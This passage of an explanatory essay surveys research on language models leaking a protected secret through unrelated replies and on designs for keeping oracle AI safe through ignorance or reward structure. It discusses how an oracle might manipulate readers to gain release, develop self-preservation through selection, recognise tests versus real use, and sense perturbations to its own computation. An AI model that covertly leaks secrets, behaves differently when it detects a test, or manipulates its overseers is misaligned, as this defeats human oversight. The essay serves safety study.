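These theories assume that somebody can identify the answers that bear on a secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a secret leaked through replies that no reviewer would have thought to block. The researchers put a random number in the prompts of eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with an instruction never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then gave the models harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a statistical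 program to guess the number from the replies.

| Length of secret | Random guessing | Best result | Two most resistant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10% | 100%, for six models | 99% and 37% |
| 2 digits | 1% | 100%, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Little or no leakage |
| 4 digits | 0.01% | 82%, for Claude Opus 4.6 | No better than chance |
| 8 digits | 10% of digits | 41% of digits, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | No better than chance |

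The first three rows give the share of secrets that the program guessed in full, and the last gives the share of individual digits it guessed. For each model and length, the researchers report the combination of task and program that leaked most, so typical results would be lower. The four-digit result is more impressive than the two-digit one because there are only 100 two-digit numbers, and every one tested had appeared in the program's training data. Only five of the 98 four-digit test numbers had appeared there.

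The resistant models were Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The program guessed the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano. Grok 4.1 Fast still counts as resistant because leakage confined to one digit in eight barely changes the average.

Most of the leakage in this experiment came from replies made up largely of numbers, while ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing. A second test used 178 real user requests and a one-digit secret. Even after the researchers deleted every digit from Claude Opus 4.6's replies, the program guessed the secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. When the researchers shuffled the secrets so that the replies no longer matched them, the success rate fell to about chance. This shows the signal was real, though guessing one digit out of ten is much easier than recovering a long secret.

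Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal facts like those that assistants store as memories. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of memories about an invented user and asked it to write routine messages. One email about productivity at work did not mention adoption, but their program correctly detected that the prompt had included a memory of reading two books about adoption.

The average result was modest. A language model that searched for explicit mentions of memories detected 8.2% of those that had been in the prompt and wrongly flagged 2.4% of those that had not. The researchers' program detected 14% at the same false-alarm rate. The test covered one user's profile, and the program only had to detect whether a given memory was present. Recovering the content of an unknown memory would be harder.

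### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models leak the secret by avoiding it. A model that has to protect the number 47 writes it less often than other numbers, even in replies where it would appear only by coincidence. Its rarity is a clue, just as the missing physics papers were to Flerov. A filter that searches the replies for the secret would not detect this leak.

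The researchers measure this avoidance, which they call suppression, as

1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often it would by chance)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as chance would predict. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed the secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

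Prompts that contained other numbers of the same length provide better evidence. The program recovered the protected number from the leaky models far more often than chance, but it did no better than chance on the other numbers. If the models were repeating or reacting to any number in the prompt, the program should have recovered those numbers too.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a long, strict confidentiality policy, the program correctly guessed 64% of the digits in the model's two-digit secrets. With a one-line request to keep the number private, it guessed 5% correctly, below the 10% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that forceful instructions can make a secret easier to recover. But they had trained the program only on replies produced under a third instruction, so part of the drop may have occurred because the milder wording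 produced a pattern the program hadn't learned. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

Further training can also increase the leakage. The researchers tested an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at four stages of training. A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The base model's replies reduced the program's uncertainty to 2.91 bits, and replies from the model after its last stage of training reduced it to 1.37 bits. This fits the proposed explanation, since later training teaches a model to follow instructions, but the evidence comes from a single model.

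Suppression is probably only part of the explanation, because avoiding a digit cannot directly account for how a program recovers it from text with all the digits removed. The instruction may change the replies in other ways that nobody has identified.

To get these results, the observer must also know which model is in use, know the secret's length, and be able to study the model's public version beforehand. The prompt must single out a particular value to protect. The secrets were random digits or yes-or-no facts about memories, so the experiments don't show whether a secret in free text, such as a company's plans, would leak the same way.

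### How well the defences work

The most reliable defence is to keep the secret, and anything correlated with it, out of the prompt. By the data-processing inequality, the replies can't then reveal the secret. For example, an assistant doesn't need a password if a separate program enters it on the login page. But this defence works only when the model can do its job without that information. An assistant that checks for drug interactions needs a list of the user's medications, even though that list gives clues to the diagnosis.

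Limiting the number of answers reduces the total leakage, provided the operator can tell users apart. If ten people can each ask 20 questions and share what they learn, the real limit is 200. An observer can also study the public version of a model without counting toward the question limit on the system that holds the secret. The proposed low-bandwidth oracle would also restrict the length of each answer, limiting how much a single reply could reveal.

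Adding random noise to answers works well for statistics, as in differential privacy, but a user may be able to remove the noise by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. *Inference Control* describes systems that prevent this by deriving the random choice from the question, so the same question always gets the same result. This is harder with a language model because users can phrase the same question in many ways.

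Fairoze and colleagues suggest training a model to write the protected value exactly as often as it would if the value were not secret. A model protecting 47 would then occasionally include 47 in an unrelated list, which would reveal nothing, because the model would do the same if the secret were 62. They have not tested this. The method seems feasible for short numbers, but for secrets in ordinary language nobody can list all the words and phrases whose frequency would have to stay the same.

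Uniform refusal means declining a whole category of questions, whatever the true answer is. It stops refusals from revealing the secret, but it doesn't prevent permitted answers from leaking it. The eight models refused every direct request for the number but still leaked it in other answers.

Giving the same refusal whatever the true answer is also withholds information from people who have good reasons to ask. If a hospital's assistant refuses to say whether Ann is a patient, it has to give the same refusal about people who were never admitted. A man trying to find the hospital where an ambulance took his father would get that refusal from every hospital he asked.

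## Whether an oracle can be kept safe by keeping it ignorant

In the cases so far, developers withheld a fact because somebody could misuse it. Some proposals for oracle AI instead withhold facts to make it harder for the oracle to manipulate the people who read its answers. An oracle with harmful goals could pursue them only by influencing these readers, which would be difficult if it knew nothing about people or didn't know that anyone was reading. This works only if the oracle doesn't infer the withheld facts from the data it needs for its job. Other designs let the oracle know its situation and try to remove its reasons for manipulating anyone.

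### Virtual worlds

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined keeping an oracle ignorant as epistemic capability control, which limits an AI by restricting the information it receives or sends out. One option is to run the oracle inside a simulation that it takes for reality. The oracle is not told that people outside built the simulation and read its answers.

Keeping an oracle ignorant may work for technical questions. Suppose engineers want a design for a lighter bridge. They could simulate a river, steel and wind, ask the oracle to design a bridge across the river, and copy the design. The oracle would need to know a lot about steel but hardly anything about people.

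To predict how voters would react to a road toll, by contrast, the oracle would need surveys, election results and newspapers, which also describe computers, AI research and the companies that run oracles. The developers could fill the simulation with artificial voters instead, but these would behave realistically only if the developers already knew how real voters behave. Changing the names of countries and parties would do little to hide their identities. In the experiment with coded cities, GPT-3.5 often worked out which city a code stood for from distances and directions alone.

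Technical questions also give an oracle clues about the outside world. If it designs a bridge in a simulation, the simulated physics must closely match ours, or the bridge might collapse when someone builds it. The questions also show what somebody wanted to know. A question chosen from a million equally likely ones carries about 20 bits of information, so 500 of them could carry 10,000 bits, although most of that would concern bridges rather than the people who want them.

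A few clues could be enough for an oracle to infer that its world is artificial, because this is a yes-or-no question. Suppose the oracle starts by giving this a probability of one in a million. Twenty independent clues, each twice as likely in an artificial world as in a real one, would raise the probability to 51%. However, an oracle that has only ever received data from a simulation might not recognise the clues, because it has nothing to compare them with. Flerov noticed the missing physics papers only because he knew what the journals should have contained. An oracle that concluded its world was artificial would still know little about the people outside, so it would find them harder to manipulate.

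### Oracles that know only science

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a related method he called "stunting", in which developers limit a system's intellectual abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware, or limit its access to information. He thought that a system stunted too little might still be dangerous, while one stunted too much would be no more useful than ordinary software. One of his examples is a superintelligent AI that has data only on a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry. It could answer questions about peptides, but all facts about human society would be withheld from it.

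Bostrom doubted that keeping an oracle ignorant would make it safe. A chemistry database also contains evidence about the people who compiled it, such as which experiments they thought worth doing and which instruments they had. If they made most of their measurements at 25°C, a reader might guess that they found this temperature comfortable. It is unclear how much more a superintelligent reader could infer, for the same reasons as in the dispute over Yudkowsky's falling apple.

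Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has described a similar design called STEM AI. Developers train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modelling anything else. It could still prove theorems or predict how proteins fold. Withholding facts about human behaviour should make the system much less able to deceive people.

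STEM AI depends less on hiding any single fact than a virtual world does. An oracle might infer from its physics problems that somebody wrote them. But to predict how a particular supervisor would respond to a false claim, it would need much more detail than physics problems contain. It should therefore take longer to learn how humans behave than to learn that they exist. The filtering experiments give this some support, although none tested whether a strong reasoning model could re-derive the withheld facts.

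Hubinger acknowledges that a system that considers only science could still design another system that considers people. He also acknowledges that such an oracle can't answer most business or political questions or help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because alignment requires thinking about people. He worries that the oracle might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align.

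### An oracle with no concept of itself

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposes in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* an oracle that learns about people but not about itself. It would learn to predict data from the internet and build a model of the world in which nothing is marked as "me". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may know from news reports that an AI project is using that computer, but it is not meant to know that it is that project.

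Users would ask this oracle for predictions instead of advice. For example, they could ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years, and then try the treatment it describes. Byrnes expects such an oracle to answer almost any question, including social ones, so it would be far more useful than STEM AI.

News about the oracle's own successes would be the most revealing data. Suppose newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has found a cure for cancer, and users then ask the system for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The most likely scenario may now be that the oracle in Mexico finds that cure too, so the system has to predict what that oracle would say. If it wrongly expects a manipulative answer, it will produce one. Byrnes considers this mistake extremely unlikely, but suggests asking only for scenarios in which the discoverers have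 no access to AI oracles.

One reader objected that training for accurate prediction might produce self-awareness, because a system predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. The reader saw no way to tell in advance whether this would happen. Byrnes partly conceded the point. He had used an idealised predictor, which searches through all computable theories, as an example of a self-unaware system. He later added a correction that the theory it selects might be self-aware even if the search is not.

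Another reader doubted that developers could remove an oracle's influence from its data. This reader had worked for a company that sold insights about advertising and removed personal details to meet European legal requirements. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people on average. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the research on matching film ratings and forum posts.

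Byrnes replied that his design doesn't depend on cleaning the data. To recognise itself in the news, the oracle would have to match the published answers with a record of having given them. He wants to keep that record out of its model of the world, which he regards as a problem of hardware and software design. The oracle would then have nothing to match the answers with, even if it read everything written about the project in Mexico.

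Even so, the reader argued, a system can come to preserve itself without knowing that it exists. Evolution produced organisms that do this without foresight. If developers keep the prediction systems whose answers happen to encourage further use and shut down the others, the surviving systems may be biased towards survival. Byrnes accepted that selection can have such effects, but he thought they would be much easier to control than those of a system that plans ahead. This seems right for a single oracle that its developers watch closely, but it is less reassuring for a market in which many companies copy whichever oracle attracts the most users.

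### How well models recognise tests

Research on evaluation awareness provides the best evidence about whether AI systems can work out their own situation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark in which nine frontier models had to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5.

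These scores convert into likelihood ratios if the ratings for each group follow bell curves of the same width and the model weights both kinds of mistake equally.

| AUROC | Tests recognised | Real conversations mistaken for tests | Likelihood ratio of "this is a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 64% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 12% | 7.2 |

At 0.83, a single judgement provides as much evidence as one purchase of the skin cream in the earlier example. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 has less than a 1% chance of being right when it judges a conversation to be a test. But test designers have to worry about the second column, because a model that recognises 88% of tests could behave differently in nearly all of them.

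*EvalDetectBench* also provides a method for repeating such measurements with newer tests and models. The researchers ask the models directly, without fine-tuning them for the task, to avoid overestimating their ability to recognise tests. They treat a model's propensity to wonder whether it is in a test and act on its conclusion as a separate matter, and don't measure it. A high score therefore shows that a model could recognise a test when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted.

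Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of six models using probes, which were also used in the Evo 2 evaluations. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers conclude that the models internally distinguish tests from real use. However, a probe may pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts, such as a multiple-choice format, even if the model doesn't treat it as a sign of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work on whether such results reflect only sensitivity to format.

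These results make it unlikely that developers could keep a general-purpose oracle ignorant of its situation, but they are much weaker evidence about an oracle that has never received most of the relevant data. The models in these studies had learned from vast amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests and of how people use chatbots, which gave them the auxiliary information to interpret clues in the prompt. An oracle trained only on chemistry would lack information about what a typical test looks like.

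A different experiment suggests that some evidence about a system's situation doesn't come from data. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, disturbed language models' activations while the models processed one sentence, either by switching off some activations, as the training technique dropout does, or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish dropout from noise.

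Developers have used dropout in training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect that it is being trained, regardless of the text it receives. The experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers told the models that there was a disturbance and gave them a list of possible answers. But the result is still a problem for Byrnes's proposal, which requires that a self-unaware oracle have no information about its own computation in its model of the world. Ordinary language models appear to have some.

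### Paying only for unread answers

Keeping an oracle ignorant would matter less if it had nothing to gain from manipulation, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) points out that an oracle judged on its accuracy has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable. For example, if it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true.

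Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. On a small, random share of occasions, an automated system erases the answer before anyone reads it, but keeps a private record. Once the real outcome is known, the system rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer.

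The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports the true average of F. A common example is S = −(F − o)². With this rule, the oracle's expected reward is

−(chance of erasure) × [variance of F if unread + (mean of F if unread − o)²]

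The oracle can't influence the variance, because nobody reads the answer in the cases that count toward its score. Its best answer is therefore the mean of F in a world where the answer remains unread. This holds even if the chance of erasure is only 1%.

If a counterfactual oracle learns that people will read a particular answer, it knows that I is 0. Every possible answer then earns nothing, including one that would persuade people to release it, so the discovery gives it no reason to manipulate anyone. The oracle also loses its reason to be accurate, so the developers lose a useful answer. By contrast, an oracle in a virtual world might gain a reason to manipulate people when it learned that they existed.

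To be useful, the counterfactual oracle still needs to be ignorant, but only of whether the system will erase its current answer. This is unusually easy to withhold because the system can make the random choice after the oracle has answered, and no earlier data need be correlated with that choice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned a fixed profit if nobody read the prediction; otherwise it earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

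For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could earn more reward by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then be 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, which is 10.5. The prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because it had inflated the profit. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its answer is wrong about what happens after people read it.

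This is an advantage for warnings, because someone who asks about the risk of a famine wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and then hopes to prevent the famine.

The design also restricts what people can ask. The automated system must be able to score erased answers, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

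The argument also assumes that the oracle optimizes only for the reward in the formula. If training has given it some other goal, a reward of zero does not remove that goal. Even without another goal, an oracle with no preference among answers might give a harmful one by chance. The argument also requires that the oracle cannot influence the scoring system or the choice of which answers to erase.

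### Limiting the length of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can know that people will read every answer. It chooses from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". An answer from a list of 32 carries at most 5 bits, which leaves little room for a persuasive message. To allow more general answers, the developers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make this estimate reliably for a system much more intelligent than people.

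The oracle's reward must depend only on its present answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. For a question about which of several shares will do best next week, the reward could be

R = (number of shares − rank of the chosen share) / (number of shares − 1)

The best share then earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Questions about share prices are risky, though, because investors who read the answer may buy the chosen share and push up its price. The design is safest when giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. A question about which of ten comets will be brightest next year meets this condition, since the answer has no effect on the comets.

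This design can handle some questions that are hard to score automatically. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could support both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can judge the results subjectively, because they see every answer.

The limit on length makes long answers harder to get. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. If developers trust messages of at most 5 bits, they could ask two oracles for half of the answer each, but only if they can check and reward the first half before requesting the second. For many questions, the first half is meaningless without the second, so they can't check it. The limit also doesn't protect private yes-or-no facts, which a single bit can reveal.

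### Calculating as if the screen were blank

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes a counterfactual oracle that never has to erase an answer in reality. The system uses a "learning world" that models the real situation, in which people see the oracle's answers on a screen, and a "planning world" that is a copy in which the screen always stays blank. The oracle chooses the answer that would be most accurate in the planning world and displays it in the real one.

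The oracle can have data showing that the real screen works, but its program evaluates each answer as if the screen were blank, much as an accountant can calculate what a company would have earned without a tax it actually paid. If the program follows this rule, the oracle has no reason to choose a self-fulfilling answer, because the answer has no effect in the world used for the calculation.

The oracle cannot easily learn what would happen with a blank screen if the real screen is never blank, because its records contain no examples. Holtman notes that the random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design solve this problem. He suggests that a more sophisticated system could instead learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, investors learn nothing about next month's share prices from an answer about rainfall, so they behave much as they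 would with no answer. This method works less well when an answer affects many parts of life.

Holtman's oracle also has the problem of the second oracle. If people in the planning world react to a blank screen by consulting another system, the prediction includes the effects of that system's answer. People would probably do this if several AI companies offered similar products.

### The Scientist AI

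*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed safety argument for Bengio's Scientist AI, mentioned at the start. The system's central part, the Predictor, starts from a prior, updates on a fixed dataset, and estimates the probability of a statement given some context. Bengio and his colleagues intend the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, so its safety can't depend on it not knowing those effects.

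Before training, developers would convert most text into statements about who said what. "Red is the best color" would become a record that a certain person said this. The Predictor would then estimate separately whether each recorded claim is true. This would encourage it to treat people's goals and deceptions as facts about those people, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate them.

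The training must also have consequence invariance, which means the developers may not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happened after people read its answers. They may still include those events as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later training run. As in Holtman's design, the Predictor can predict the consequences of an answer without being rewarded for them.

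Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. Suppose the developers allow the odds to double at most. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.5% with it, the odds rise about fivefold, so the system withholds the answer.

The main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

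probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far they are from the ideal one, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

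These numbers are invented for illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small but don't measure them for an actual system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the probability as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. Most of the uncertainty is about whether a real system would meet those conditions.

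The argument for a small R is that a harmful plan would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many related questions in a coordinated way. If a plan needed 20 such errors, each with an independent probability of 10%, the probability of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But the errors may have a common cause. For example, a network that misunderstands how a certain poison spreads might underestimate the danger in all 20 answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover danger that the data don't reveal, because even the ideal Predictor would then be wrong.

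If developers keep to the rules, C should be small because nothing in training directly favours dangerous Predictors. But a company that went back to an older version because customers preferred its answers would be selecting Predictors by their consequences, the kind of selection Byrnes's reader warned about.

Another weakness is that training may not make an oracle honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report what the system believes. Developers can reward correct answers in training and hope that this produces honesty, but truthful and honest answers coincide only under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues reduce the problem by having a component called the Explainer write out intermediate claims in ordinary language, and another called the Predictor estimate how probable each claim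 is. This solves only part of the problem because, as they acknowledge, a network could also hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the system with adversarial questions, or the interaction of several Predictors. Parts of the design are also unfinished. In particular, it specifies what converting the text must achieve but doesn't include a complete method for doing it.

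The Scientist AI would be particularly hard to keep ignorant, because its developers want it to come as close as possible to the ideal observer in the impossibility proofs. If the data determine someone's diagnosis, a better Predictor is more likely to infer it. The guardrail could withhold the answer, but only if the developers had listed the disclosure as a harm. Even then, the refusal could be a clue.

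### What each design depends on

A developer can read a reward rule in code, but can't look up everything that a system has inferred. This favours designs that make an oracle's score independent of how people react to its answers over designs that rely on ignorance. But reading the rule doesn't show whether a trained network has acquired other goals. The two approaches could also be combined. A counterfactual oracle trained only on science would have less to gain from manipulation and know less about how to do it, though it could answer only scientific questions whose outcomes a machine can check.

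| Design | What must remain unknown to the oracle | What must remain independent | What usefulness is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual world | That its world is artificial and people outside read its answers | The simulation's contents from facts about the people running it | Most questions about real people and institutions |
| Stunting | Whatever the developers left out | The remaining data from what they left out | Any question that needs the missing data or more computing power |
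| STEM AI | How people think and behave | Scientific problems from detailed facts about people | Social, political and business questions, and most work on AI alignment |
| Self-unaware oracle | That it is one of the systems it knows about | Its model of the world from information about its own computation | Direct advice, and training by reward for its actions |
| Counterfactual oracle | Whether the present answer will be erased (for usefulness only) | The erasure and the scored outcome from the answer | Questions that a machine can't score, and accuracy about what happens once people read the answer |
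| Low-bandwidth oracle | Nothing | The reward for each answer from later answers | Long or detailed answers |
| Holtman's planning-world oracle | Nothing | The outcome used in the calculation from the answer on display | Accuracy about what happens once people read the answer |
| Scientist AI | Nothing | Training from the consequences of releasing answers | Answers that the guardrail withholds, and training on users' reactions |
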